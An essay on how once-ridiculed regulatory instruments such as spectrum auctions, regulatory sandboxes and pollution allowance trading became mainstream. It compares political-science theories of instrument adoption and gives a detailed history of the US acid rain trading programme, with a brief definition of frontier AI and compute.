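# How once-strange regulatory instruments became mainstream, and what that predicts for AI governance

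## Regulatory instruments, and how a strange one becomes normal

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses users of the radio spectrum, should sell its licences at auction. When he came to explain the idea, the commissioners' first question was whether it was all a big joke, according to *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90* by Hazlett, an economist and firm supporter of auctions. In March 1995 the FCC closed an auction of 99 licences for mobile telephone services with winning bids totalling $7.0 billion (FCC, *Completed Spectrum Auctions*).

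Other tools of government have a similar history. Economists proposed trading in the right to pollute more than twenty years before the United States wrote it into national law. Letting selected firms try out products under relaxed rules dates only from the 2010s, but is now routine in many countries. The reasons such proposals became ordinary practice bear on how far anyone can predict the fate of current unusual proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI).

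### Kinds of instrument

In *Policy instruments*, Althaus, Bridgman and Davis define policy instruments as the means governments use to achieve their ends, including persuasion and storytelling as well as money and law. Regulatory instruments are those that influence the conduct of firms and individuals, such as fixed standards, taxes, tradable permits and licences. A government that wants less sulphur in the air can order power stations to fit filters, tax each ton, or issue a limited number of permits, and people who agree on the aim have fought for years over which to use.

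Prescriptive regulation, also called command-and-control, requires each firm to take particular actions or use particular equipment. For example, a rule may require seat belts in every new car. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) says such rules provide a high level of certainty and are easy to check where they name the equipment. An inspector who cannot measure the smoke can still see whether the filter is there. But these rules treat different firms alike, and many also leave total pollution uncontrolled, because a limit on each plant's rate of emission allows pollution to grow as firms build more plants or produce more.

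A market-based instrument puts a price on the regulated conduct, or creates a limited number of rights to engage in it, and leaves each firm to decide how to respond. A charge for plastic bags works this way. So does cap-and-trade, in which the government caps total emissions of a pollutant and divides the total into allowances that firms may buy and sell, each permitting one unit of emissions, usually one ton. Suppose two power stations emit 100 tons each and the government wants the total down to 100. Cutting a ton costs the first station $100 and the second $400. Ordering both to halve their emissions would cost the first $5,000 and the second $20,000, or $25,000 in total. If each station instead receives 50 allowances, the second will pay up to $400 for another one and the first will accept anything above $100. The first therefore cuts all 100 of its tons and sells its 50 allowances to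 the second, which achieves the same total reduction for $10,000. In real plants each further ton costs more to cut than the last, so the firms trade until the next ton would cost both the same.

Experimental instruments loosen a rule for a few participants and a limited time so that the regulator can watch what happens. For example, a city might let one company rent out electric scooters in two districts for six months before deciding about the rest of the city. The formal version is the regulatory sandbox, in which selected firms test a product on real customers for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision and with adjusted rules. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) describes sandboxes as a way to understand an innovation's risks and opportunities and to work out what the lasting rules should be. The OECD acknowledges elsewhere that no definition is universally accepted,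 so any count of the world's sandboxes depends heavily on the definition used.

The three kinds overlap, and one instrument can be prescriptive in one respect and market-based in another. A spectrum licence, which is permission to use a given band of radio frequencies in a given area, is prescriptive when it dictates the service, the power and the equipment. Auctioning the licence changes only who receives it. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) argue in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that governments have widely adopted Coase's auctions but stopped well short of his larger proposal, which was to let owners of frequencies decide what to use them for.

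### Strange, mainstream and adopted

A proposal counts as strange at a given date if it meets at least two of three criteria: there is a record of people ridiculing it, it has no legislative sponsor, and no working example of it exists.

Evidence that an instrument was ridiculed has to come from the time itself, because people who win an argument tend to exaggerate how isolated they once were. Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed spectrum auctions in 1951. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) quotes the printed reply of Dallas Smythe, an FCC chief economist, who wrote that it was "merely the fashion of economists to amuse themselves" with such schemes. Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade* reports that opponents of pollution trading in the 1980s called it "a license to kill".

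A proposal lacks a sponsor when no legislator has put it into a bill. Auctions had a sponsor, but only barely, because Congressman Henry Reuss introduced an unsuccessful bill to auction television licences in 1958. A proposal lacks a working example when no government has it in operation. Auctions lacked one until New Zealand held some in 1989.

An instrument is mainstream once several jurisdictions have adopted it and officials treat it as a standard option. Official manuals are good evidence of the second. The EPA's guidance for its analysts describes allowance trading alongside taxes and technology standards, with the drawbacks of each, and the Government of Canada has a written policy on how its departments are to use sandboxes. Hazlett and colleagues count more than 30 countries besides the United States that have auctioned wireless licences, and call competitive bidding the "default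 tool" for awarding them. An instrument can be mainstream without being dominant. The EPA notes that prescriptive rules are still used frequently and that the law sometimes requires them.

An instrument is adopted once it has legal authority and is in operation, whether or not it works well. In 2003 the EPA encouraged states to set up water pollution trading, and by 2014 it had identified 19 nutrient trading programmes in 11 states, but most of the trades took place in three of those states. Farms and other scattered sources faced no enforceable cap, so there was little reason to trade. These programmes count as adopted even though they achieved little.

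### Six dates

Six dates are enough to describe the career of any instrument and to compare one with another.

- The first published proposal is the earliest printed text that sets out the instrument clearly enough for someone to build it. For pollution allowances the date is 1968, when the Toronto economist John Dales described tradable permits.
- The first trial is a small or temporary use before general adoption. The EPA had tried emissions trading on a small scale before the acid rain law of 1990, with little success.
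- The first legal authority is the statute or ruling that allows a regulator to use the instrument. Congress gave it for spectrum auctions in 1993.
- The first operation is the day on which the instrument begins to bind or serve real firms. Acid rain allowances first changed hands in May 1992, but the cap took effect in 1995, and 1995 is the date that counts, since allowances without a cap limit nothing.
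- Spread to other governments, which political scientists call diffusion, starts with the second government to adopt.
- Reversal is the date on which a government abolishes the instrument or lets its authority lapse. This happened to the FCC, which went four years without an auction before a sale in 2026 brought in gross bids of more than $3.5 billion.

The dates do not always fall in this order, and some nearly coincide. ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, dates the emergence of sandboxes in the UK, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and Abu Dhabi to 2016, so they began operating and spread at almost the same time. The first FCC auctions were both a trial and the first real use of the instrument. The Congressional Budget Office's *The FCC Auctions and the Future of Radio Spectrum Management* (1997) described them as a "five-year experiment". The gap between proposal and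 authority needs the most explanation. It was 42 years for spectrum auctions and 22 for pollution allowances.

### Seven candidate causes

An instrument may win acceptance for reasons other than solving a problem better than its rivals. In *Policy instruments as innovation in governance*, Voß traces emissions trading from an option on paper through a prototype to wide use. He concludes that it developed according to its own dynamics, partly independent of the problems it was supposed to solve. Seven factors are the main candidates for what else shaped its development.

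| Factor | Definition | Sign that it was present |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of the existing method | The procedure already in use can no longer do its job. | Backlogs, lost court cases, or officials' written requests for a replacement |
| Crisis | A sudden and widely noticed event forces a subject onto the agenda. | A dated event that legislators name when they act |
| Advocacy coalition | People in different organisations share beliefs about a policy and work together for it over years. | The same people in drafts, testimony and campaigns, year after year |
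| Pilot | Someone tries the instrument on a small scale before general adoption. | A trial with participants and results that predate the law |
| Academic framing | Scholars recast the problem so that the instrument looks like the natural answer. | Earlier publications whose terms officials then use |
| Gains for established players or the treasury | Firms already in the field, or the public budget, stand to profit. | Free permits, protected licences, or expected revenue in budget papers |
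| Measurability | The regulator can count what it wants to control, reliably and at bearable cost. | A working meter, register or reporting system at launch |

A policy entrepreneur, unlike an advocacy coalition, is one person who puts time and reputation into getting a particular idea adopted. The two often go together. Fred Krupp, president of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, called the incoming White House counsel after the 1988 election to press for emissions trading, and Krupp's staff were soon helping to draft the bill.

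Crises, slow problems and breakdowns are easy to confuse because all of them lead people to say that something must be done. A crisis has a date, such as the day a bank fails, and legislators may be citing it within weeks. A slow problem, such as acid rain, does damage for years without any such date. Sulphur dioxide from American power stations harmed lakes and forests across eastern Canada and the United States through the 1980s, while Congress introduced and rejected 70 bills, by Smithsonian magazine's count. A breakdown is the failure of a procedure, and the public may hardly notice it. In the 1980s the FCC had more than 1,400 cellular telephone licences to award, far too many for its usual hearings, so it turned to lotteries. It received nearly 400,000 applications, many from companies that relied on "application mills", and Hazlett estimates that the scramble wasted between $500 million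 and $1 billion.

Slow problems are not among the seven factors. Nearly every proposal responds to a slow problem, whether or not a government adopts it, so such a problem can explain why people wanted a remedy but not why they got it in a particular year. The acid rain deadlock is a borderline case. It is probably best counted as a breakdown, since the familiar remedy, a law ordering utilities to install scrubbers, had repeatedly failed to pass, although on a stricter reading no procedure was yet in place to break down. A breakdown also doesn't determine which instrument comes next. When hearings became unworkable, the FCC asked for power to hold auctions as well as lotteries, but in 1981 Congress allowed only lotteries.

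### Frontier AI and compute

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it produces useful text, images or actions, rather than writing it line by line. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within a year. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in operations such as single additions or multiplications. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A machine performing a trillion operations a second would need over 300,000 years for that, so developers spread the work across many thousands of specialised chips in data centres.

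Regulators are interested in compute partly because they can count it, as they count tons of sulphur dioxide. But a ton of sulphur dioxide is itself the harm, or very close to it, while compute is an input. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly in what they can do and how safely they do it.

### The trouble with studying successes

A feature common to successful instruments is a poor predictor of success if it was also common among the failures. Suppose professors had argued for ten out of ten instruments that won acceptance, but also for nine out of ten proposals that failed. Their support would then help very little in predicting which proposals will succeed. Early ridicule can mislead in the same way. People retell the joke about Coase because the auctions were eventually held, and ridicule of proposals that failed is less likely to be remembered.

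The same difficulty arises within a single case. Hazlett lists the failed attempts to charge for American spectrum between 1927 and 1992, and by the end of that period almost everything that might seem to explain the eventual success was already in place. Scholars had argued for auctions since 1951, President Carter had called for them in 1979, and the FCC and the White House budget office had asked for them nearly every year from 1981. Congress refused each time. Academic backing may have been necessary, but something else must explain why Congress agreed in 1993.

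Seven factors, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and a handful of well-documented histories will cover only a few. It helps to check failed proposals for the same seven factors as successful ones, and to rely on evidence from before anyone knew the outcome.

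## Theories of why new instruments are adopted

A list of seven factors does not show the order in which they act or whether they depend on one another. Political scientists, economists and sociologists have offered fuller explanations, five of which apply directly to new instruments. The five differ on whether the problem or the instrument comes first, and on how much evidence influences decision-makers.

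### Multiple streams

According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the American political scientist John Kingdon wrote *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to explain policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Smoke from a power station, for instance, may be a matter of health, fairness between states or the price of electricity. Kingdon divided the activity around government into three streams. In the problem stream, people press for attention to something that is going wrong. In the policy stream, specialists develop and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of office and shifts in public mood.

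The streams run largely separately until an event such as a disaster or a change of government opens a window of opportunity. A policy entrepreneur then has a short time to present a ready proposal as the solution to the current problem and to show politicians why they should want it. Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Policymakers responding to a crisis therefore choose from proposals that already exist.

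Kingdon's theory would be weaker if legislators regularly chose instruments invented after the crisis began, or if they acted in quiet years with no visible window. But a historian who looks hard enough can find a window before almost any law. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, similarly complains that the concepts are flexible enough to fit most settings and that most scholars apply them superficially. Cairney responds by drawing on many empirical studies to give one account of what successful entrepreneurs do. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) object that Kingdon left it unclear who acts in each stream, and they propose a different kind of group for each.

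Kingdon also wrote mainly about agendas, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats formal adoption as a further step. The repeated failure of requests for spectrum auctions shows that an instrument can be on the agenda for a long time without being adopted.

### Advocacy coalitions

*An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988), by the American political scientist Paul Sabatier, examines policy change over a decade or more. Sabatier later developed the framework with Hank Jenkins-Smith. It focuses on the policy subsystem, meaning all the people in different institutions concerned with one subject, such as air pollution. Those who share beliefs form coalitions, which compete with each other.

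Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a policy area, for example the belief that nobody should be able to buy a right to pollute. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how large a power station must be before a rule covers it. People filter new evidence through these beliefs, and they remember losses better than gains. As a result, they tend to think their opponents are more powerful and more malicious than they are, which the framework's users call the "devil shift".

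Research and experience can change secondary beliefs fairly easily. Over many years they may also change deeper ones, an effect that *Knowledge, Policy-Oriented Learning, and Policy Change* (1987), a forerunner of the framework, calls the "enlightenment function" of policy research. The core of a policy usually changes only after an event outside the subsystem, such as an election or a recession, strengthens one coalition against another. A coalition must therefore be at work years before adoption. It would count against Sabatier's framework if a major new instrument passed with no lasting group behind it, or if opponents gave up a policy core belief after seeing the results of one trial.

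Edella Schlager, also a political scientist, objected in 1995 that shared beliefs do not explain cooperation, since each member can leave the work to the others. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith answered that the devil shift gives members part of their motive to cooperate, because people who overestimate their opponents also overestimate what they would lose by staying out. *Plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose?* (2017), a review of Sabatier's paper, describes continual revision of the framework since 1988. The revisions have answered particular objections but made the framework harder to refute.

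### Interest groups

Sabatier holds that people enter politics to put their beliefs into action, but economists have more often started from material gain. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. An industry may want cash, protection from new rivals, restraints on competing products, or fixed prices, and it gives a political party votes and resources in return. The party can accept the bargain because the people who bear the cost seldom resist. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, give the example of American peanut rules in the 1980s, which cost each consumer $1.23 a year and earned each peanut farmer $11,100.

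Stigler also asked why an industry prefers one form of help to another. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, though refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler argued that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner, while quotas went to the firms already in the business.

The same reasoning applies to pollution. Suppose a power station emits 100 tons, can cut 50 of them for $100 each, and would have to spend $300 on each further ton. With 50 free allowances it spends $5,000. If it must buy those allowances at $200 each, or pay a tax at that rate, it spends $15,000 and emits the same amount. Established firms should therefore prefer free allowances to auctions and taxes. Free allowances also give them an advantage over newcomers, who have to buy allowances from them. Keohane and colleagues observe that American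 schemes have nearly always given the allowances away. Legislators can use free allowances to reward particular firms and regions. They often like fixed standards too, because these hide the cost in consumer prices.

Interest-group theory holds that a new instrument is adopted only if there is already an organised group that stands to gain from it. Stigler thought it futile to preach to regulators, because only a change in their political support would change their conduct. Hazlett uses interest groups to explain the long delay in spectrum auctions. The strongest evidence against this theory would be an instrument that became law although established firms united against it and no other organised group gained. Keohane and colleagues give ideas a larger role. They attribute the growing use of market-based instruments partly to wider understanding of economics, the rising cost of pollution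 control, and campaign groups seeking a distinctive position. They also expect a new instrument to meet least resistance where the problem is new and no older rule has defenders. They acknowledged that very few of these arguments had been tested empirically.

Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989) traces the main objections. Richard Posner, an early critic, pointed out that regulators often favour people other than producers, as when they made American railways keep running passenger trains the companies wanted to drop. Sam Peltzman, an economist in Stigler's tradition, replied that politicians look for votes wherever they are easiest to win, and will take some profit from producers to please selected consumers. This explains why the railways had to keep the trains, but it also means that the industry is no longer the only group expected to benefit from regulation.

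If regulation was profitable for the regulated industries, it is hard to see why they let the United States dismantle much of it in the 1970s and 1980s. Peltzman (1989) answered in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* that politicians should be expected to abandon rules that are no longer profitable. Railways fit this explanation, since regulation had become unprofitable for them by the early 1970s and they then supported its removal. Trucking doesn't, because its unionised workers were still earning a growing wage premium of more than 30 percent. Roger Noll and Michael Levine also disputed some of the cases that seemed to fit better, contending that the returns to regulation in airlines and telephones were rising when deregulation came. Peltzman has since put Stigler's rule in less absolute terms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on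 Regulation* (2022).

### Diffusion between governments

Stigler and Peltzman looked for causes inside one country. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies of how markets and democracy spread, take as their null hypothesis that each government decides independently. They define diffusion as occurring when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions. Selling state-owned firms was a radical idea in Margaret Thatcher's 1979 election manifesto, but within twenty years it was a major part of economic policy in rich and poor countries. The number of adopters followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. The curve alone does not prove diffusion, because one shock, such as a fall in transport costs, can move many governments toward the same policy at once.

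Simmons and colleagues separate four mechanisms and suggest a test for each. They call the last two emulation and coercion.

- **Learning.** Officials see how a policy worked elsewhere and revise their beliefs, not always correctly. Measurable success in one country should then make adoption elsewhere more likely.
- **Competition.** A government copies a rival for fear of losing investment or exports, even if it would rather keep its old rules. Adoption should follow the choices of a country's direct competitors, and general openness to trade should matter less.
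- **Imitation.** Officials cannot tell whether the policy works, and they follow respected experts or countries they regard as peers. Shared language, religion or professional networks should predict adoption after allowing for the other mechanisms.
- **Pressure.** A stronger government, or a lender such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), makes adoption a condition of something the weaker government needs. The stronger party must have favoured the policy, and the adopters must have depended on it.

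The studies point to different mechanisms for different policies. Developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors had done so. When rich countries cut public employment, they acted on evidence that smaller government helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that it did not. Researchers might easily mistake this selective learning for a fair reading of the evidence.

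Diffusion cannot explain why the first government adopted an instrument, because it requires an earlier adopter elsewhere. The account would fail if domestic conditions alone predicted when each government adopted. Its main weakness, which Simmons and colleagues acknowledge, is that the mechanisms overlap. A country that borrows from the IMF may adopt a policy because the loan requires it or because it has come to share the Fund's ideas, and a country that learns only from its neighbours is close to imitating them. Their answer is to test the mechanisms side by side and to interpret the statistics with detailed knowledge of each policy.

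### Instrument constituencies

The remaining account starts with the instrument. *Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation* (Voß and Simons 2014) uses emissions trading to describe how people gather around a tool of government. A worked-out model interests officials with a problem to solve because it offers the prospect of results. It also offers new roles, for instance to researchers who refine it, consultants who design schemes and firms that broker the trades. Their work makes the instrument easier to use, and each new scheme creates more work for them, so they have reason to look for other problems the instrument might solve.

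Voß and Simons argue that the members of a constituency are held together more by entangled practices than by shared convictions, which unite an advocacy coalition. They need not agree about much. A campaigner who wants cleaner air and a broker who wants commissions can both depend on the same market. *Politics by other means*, a study of the years before carbon trading, describes how the constituency for emissions trading linked the theoretical model to real-world trials and so gained the authority to define what made the instrument superior. The people who judged the trials often had a stake in the instrument's success.

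This account requires that a usable instrument, and a group that works on it, exist before wide adoption. If the specialists, consultants and associations appeared only after governments had chosen the instrument, this constituency would be a result of adoption rather than a cause. An instrument that spread widely although nobody's career depended on it would also be evidence against the account.

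One could object that a constituency is just an interest group, since brokers profit from trading much as farmers profit from quotas. Voß and Simons can reply that its members may start without a common strategy and develop one only by working together. In practice the difference can be small. For example, *Who Built Emissions Trading?*, a conference paper of August 2026, applies the concept of a constituency to the members of a business association between 2002 and 2025.

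### Rival predictions

The most useful disagreements between the accounts are those that dates and votes can settle. If a crisis only selects among existing instruments, a detailed version of the instrument should have been published before the crisis. If pilots persuade opponents, some people on record against the instrument, and not just the undecided, should come to support it after the results. If academic work causes adoption, it should reach officials before they choose, and a burst of supportive studies after the decision would suggest that the studies served to justify it. Some of the original works do not address these questions, so several entries below are inferred from the logic of an account.

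| Account | What does a crisis do? | What does a pilot do? | What does academic work do? | Can established firms stop adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Picks a solution that specialists have already prepared | Makes a proposal look workable before a window opens | Adds to the stock of proposals, long before adoption | Often, but a window can weaken them for a short time |
| Advocacy coalitions | Strengthens one existing coalition against another | Reassures supporters and settles details, while opponents explain the results away | Changes beliefs over a decade or more, and serves as ammunition meanwhile | Only as part of a stronger coalition |
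| Interest groups | Changes who stands to gain | Shows firms whether they will profit, and they change sides accordingly | Mostly justifies what interests have chosen, though it can help legislators understand an option | Usually, unless the law compensates them or a stronger group gains |
| Diffusion | Sends officials abroad to look for a model | Persuades doubters in other countries if they are learning, and matters little if they are imitating | Causes adoption where experts in several countries agree | Less easily once competing countries have adopted |
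| Instrument constituencies | Gives an existing instrument a new problem to solve | Recruits officials and firms, and improves the instrument | Builds the instrument beforehand and defends it afterwards | Less easily once some of them earn money from the instrument |

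## Case history: trading pollution allowances

Pollution trading has gone through every stage from first proposal to reversal, and its history is unusually well documented. It can therefore settle some disagreements between the theories, especially about what pilots and academic work contribute.

### Price and allocation

In the earlier example, trading let two power stations that emitted 100 tons each halve their total for $10,000 instead of $25,000. The allowance price determines how they divide the $15,000 they save. The price can fall anywhere between the $100 a ton that cuts cost the first station and the $400 they cost the second. Suppose it is $250 and each station starts with 50 free allowances. The first spends $10,000 on cutting all its emissions and sells its allowances to the second for $12,500, so it makes $2,500, whereas equal cuts would have cost it $5,000. The second pays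 $12,500 for the allowances instead of $20,000 for cuts, so each station is $7,500 better off than under equal cuts.

If the government gives all 100 allowances to the second station, that station keeps them, because the first will not pay $400 for one. The first then has to cut all 100 of its tons. If the first station gets all 100 allowances instead, it sells them to the second and still cuts all its tons. The first station makes the same cuts however the government distributes the allowances, and the distribution changes only how much each station pays.

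The economist David Montgomery proved the general result in 1972. Take a firm that would emit *e* tons without controls. It cuts *a* tons at a cost of *C(a)*, holds *A* free allowances and faces an allowance price of *p*. Its total cost is

*C(a)* + *p*(*e* − *a* − *A*).

The second term is what the firm pays for the allowances it lacks, or earns from those it can spare. The firm's total cost is lowest when cutting one more ton would cost *p*. *A* doesn't affect that choice, so every firm cuts to the same cost per ton, however many allowances it received. No other division of the same total cuts would be cheaper. This simple version of the argument assumes that trading costs little and that a ton does the same harm wherever a firm emits it. Under those assumptions, legislators can hand out free allowances to win votes without raising the total cost of the cuts.

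### Theory and improvisation

Montgomery built on a 1960 article in which Ronald Coase argued that polluters and their neighbours could often do best by bargaining over rights. Thomas Crocker applied the idea to air pollution in 1966, and John Dales applied it to water pollution in 1968. National law followed 24 years after Crocker's proposal. Gorman and Solomon (2002) write in *The Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading* that the purpose of such a market was unclear at first. People who wanted clean air might bid against factories to determine how much pollution society should accept, or government might fix the total and use the market only to divide it up. Few people wanted economics to decide how clean the air should be, so only the second version was viable.

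Historians disagree about how much the economists influenced the first programmes. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) credits academic work with eventually leading the EPA to experiment. Gorman and Solomon argue that the first programmes were an unintended consequence of the Clean Air Act of 1970. That law gave states until 1975 to meet health-based air standards, and many cities missed the deadline. Any new factory in such a city would add to pollution that already exceeded the legal limit, but banning industrial growth was politically impossible. Officials needed a way to allow new sources without raising total pollution, and between 1974 and 1979 they improvised four devices.

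- Netting (1974) let a firm that altered its plant escape the strict standards for new sources if it cut emissions elsewhere on the same site.
- Offsets (1976) let a firm open a new source in an area that broke the standards if it secured a larger cut from existing sources in the same area.
- Bubbles (1979) let a firm treat several chimneys as one, so that it could exceed the limit at one by doing better at another.
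- Banking (1979) let a firm save its extra cuts as credits for later use.

A 3M tape factory in Pennsylvania used a bubble in the 1980s. State rules required a 74 percent cut in solvent emissions from each of ten machines. 3M reduced production on two lines, replaced one machine with a solvent-free model and left the others unchanged. It achieved the required cut overall and saved several million dollars. Trades between firms were harder to arrange. When Jack Evans wanted to build an oil refinery in Virginia, EPA officials suggested he get offsets by paying to clean up a competitor's refinery, which struck him as absurd.

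The dates support Gorman and Solomon's account. Each device was a response to a legal problem, and none set a fixed total for emissions, which Montgomery's argument requires. Most firms got their offsets by replacing their own old equipment. In most areas nobody had measured emissions at the start, so nobody knew whether a trade reduced pollution. One analysis found that netting in southern California added 173,000 pounds of hydrocarbons a day between 1976 and 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, challenged the bubble policy up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1984. Offsets also established that a firm already polluting had a licence to continue and could sell it. Gorman and Solomon observe that this principle has never had the debate it deserved.

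### Lead in petrol

A second pilot went better. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975. Lead destroys the converters, and the EPA set falling limits on the average lead content of petrol. Small refineries had temporary, easier limits, but when these were about to expire in 1982, few had bought the equipment they needed. Extending the easier limits would have rewarded them for waiting, so the EPA let refineries meet the limits jointly by averaging their lead use. A refinery that used less lead than its limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more, and from 1985 it could also save the unused allowance for later.

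More than half of all refineries took part in lead trading at its peak in 1985. They traded 15 percent of the lead rights and banked 35 percent. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) estimates that trading saved about $250 million a year compared with the same phase-out without it. Some refiners cheated by overstating their petrol sales, and one received a $40 million fine in 1986. But the EPA could check refiners' reports against the records of lead additive manufacturers, and competitors reported some of the violators.

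The two pilots differed in whether they had a firm limit and a way of counting. The first had poor results, which left many EPA staff distrustful of trading, according to Smithsonian magazine. The lead programme gave regulators more confidence and won trading an influential supporter in C. Boyden Gray, who had advised Vice President George H. W. Bush on the phase-out and became White House counsel when Bush became president in 1989. There is little sign that either pilot converted opponents, since most environmental groups were still hostile in 1989. The pilots helped mainly by recruiting supporters and improving the design, much as the theory of instrument constituencies predicts.

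### Breaking the acid rain deadlock

Acid rain was partly a product of earlier regulation. To meet local air standards, utilities had built more than 400 tall chimneys, which sent sulphur dioxide high enough to fall as acid hundreds of miles away. In 1977 Congress had required scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, at every new coal plant. Since even plants burning low-sulphur western coal had to install them, the rule protected the high-sulphur mines of the Midwest and the Appalachians. Any further law would hurt one region or the other. Letting plants choose how to cut emissions would lead many to switch to western coal, putting eastern miners out of work, while requiring scrubbers at every plant would make western states pay for a problem they had hardly caused. More than 70 acid rain bills had failed by 1989. President Reagan opposed new controls, and the Senate majority leader,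 Robert Byrd, came from the coal state of West Virginia.

Meanwhile, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) had hired economists, which was unusual for a campaign group. Its president, Fred Krupp, recalled another group's leader calling economics "an advanced form of brain disease". *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (McCauley, Barron and Coleman) describes how two senators, John Heinz and Timothy Wirth, decided in May 1988 to commission a study of market incentives, called Project 88, and put it before both presidential candidates. Heinz was a Republican from Pennsylvania, which mined high-sulphur coal, and Wirth was a Democrat from Colorado, which mined the low-sulphur kind. They were old school friends, and both their wives sat on EDF's board. Robert Stavins, an economist who had worked for EDF, directed the study and had a draft ready by August.

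McCauley and colleagues concede that Project 88 failed to shape the campaign debate, its original aim. It proved more useful after the election, when the White House was looking for a clean air policy. Roger Porter, who led Bush's team, said it "gave people some cover", because sceptical Democrats would consider an idea with a Democratic sponsor that they would have dismissed from the administration.

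The election had changed the politics in two ways. Bush, whose strategists wanted suburban voters in a few closely fought states, had promised to cut acid rain. In November 1988 George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered badly from acid rain, was elected to succeed Byrd as majority leader. Chan and colleagues suggest that the absence of a crisis left room for a calmer choice of instrument, although a hot and smoggy summer had raised concern about the environment. This sequence fits Kingdon's account well, because a detailed proposal existed before the election opened a policy window.

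The White House's first draft of the bill lacked the instrument's main component, a cap on total emissions, and limited only the rate of emissions at the dirtiest plants. EDF refused to support trading without a cap. John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, said a cap would "shut the economy down", but Bush accepted it and chose a cut of ten million tons over the eight million his advisers recommended. Consultants to the EPA had estimated that conventional rules requiring utilities to cut nine million tons would cost $6–7 billion a year, and that even very limited trading would reduce this to $3.3 billion. Brian McLean, an EPA official, then simplified the design. Every plant would measure its emissions continuously and show at the end of the year that it held enough allowances to cover them. Regulators would no longer have to approve each trade, a requirement that had slowed the schemes of the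 1970s.

Giving utilities free allowances overcame much of the remaining opposition. Utilities already faced billions of dollars in new costs, and Chan and colleagues report that Congress and the administration thought it politically untenable to charge them for their remaining emissions as well. The allowances were worth about $2 billion a year, and members of Congress fought to get more of them for plants in their own districts. Utilities that installed scrubbers got a bonus, which helped high-sulphur coal mines. Joseph Goffman, an EDF lawyer who had moved to the Senate staff, helped insert a clause that shrank every allocation in proportion if the total exceeded the cap. The total exceeded it by about 10 percent, so the favours changed who paid without changing the total cut in emissions.

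Interest-group theory explains this bargaining better than it explains the proposal's origin. Utilities did not ask for allowance trading, and a broker spent 18 months trying to persuade one to make the first purchase. They accepted it in return for free allowances. Western coal producers stood to gain from the start, while the miners' union stood to lose. Byrd's amendment to compensate displaced miners failed narrowly after pressure from the White House.

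The Senate passed its clean air bill by 89 votes to 11 in April 1990, and the House passed its version by 401 to 21 in May. Both chambers approved a combined bill in October by similar margins, and Bush signed it on 15 November. These majorities are weak evidence of support for trading, because the bill also covered smog, car exhausts and toxic chemicals. The Senate's environment committee had produced a bill without emissions trading, and senators and the White House negotiated the final text in late-night talks.

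Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. Stavins ran Project 88, Schmalensee served on Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, and Heinz family foundations were partners in the study by McCauley and colleagues. Former White House officials told a workshop in 2011 that Congress would not have accepted trading without EDF's backing. That may be right, but the claim relies on the memories of EDF's allies. The election results, the change of Senate leader and the geography of coal can be checked without relying on anyone's memory.

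### The right to pollute

Most environmental groups objected on principle, arguing that letting firms pay to pollute entitled them to do harm. At one lunch the chair of the Sierra Club, one of the largest American groups, called tradable permits immoral because they would create a right to pollute. Heinz answered that companies had always had that right and would now have to pay for it. But the law gave utilities nearly all their allowances free, so they paid only in the sense that using an allowance meant giving up the chance to sell it.

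Members of the Clean Air Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, debated a motion to censure EDF for backing trading and for talking to a Republican White House. They came to accept the acid rain plan because it contained the ten-million-ton cut and the cap on total emissions that they had sought for years. They accepted it as a bargain, without changing their beliefs, and did so five years before the cap took effect, so the program's results cannot explain their decision.

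Some groups later changed their views. By 2002 the NRDC, which had fought the bubble policy in court, supported most advanced forms of trading. The Sierra Club and Greenpeace still objected, but often on grounds of design and fairness, such as the risk that pollution would concentrate in poor neighbourhoods. The shift took more than a decade, which roughly fits Sabatier's framework.

### Results

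The EPA's Acid Rain Program began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest coal-burning units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, with a long-term limit of 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. Owners had to pay $2,000 for each ton they emitted beyond their allowances, and nearly all complied with the program.

Sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell 36 percent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while the stations generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions reached the long-term limit in 2007 and dropped to 5.1 million tons in 2010, partly in response to a stricter rule issued in 2005.

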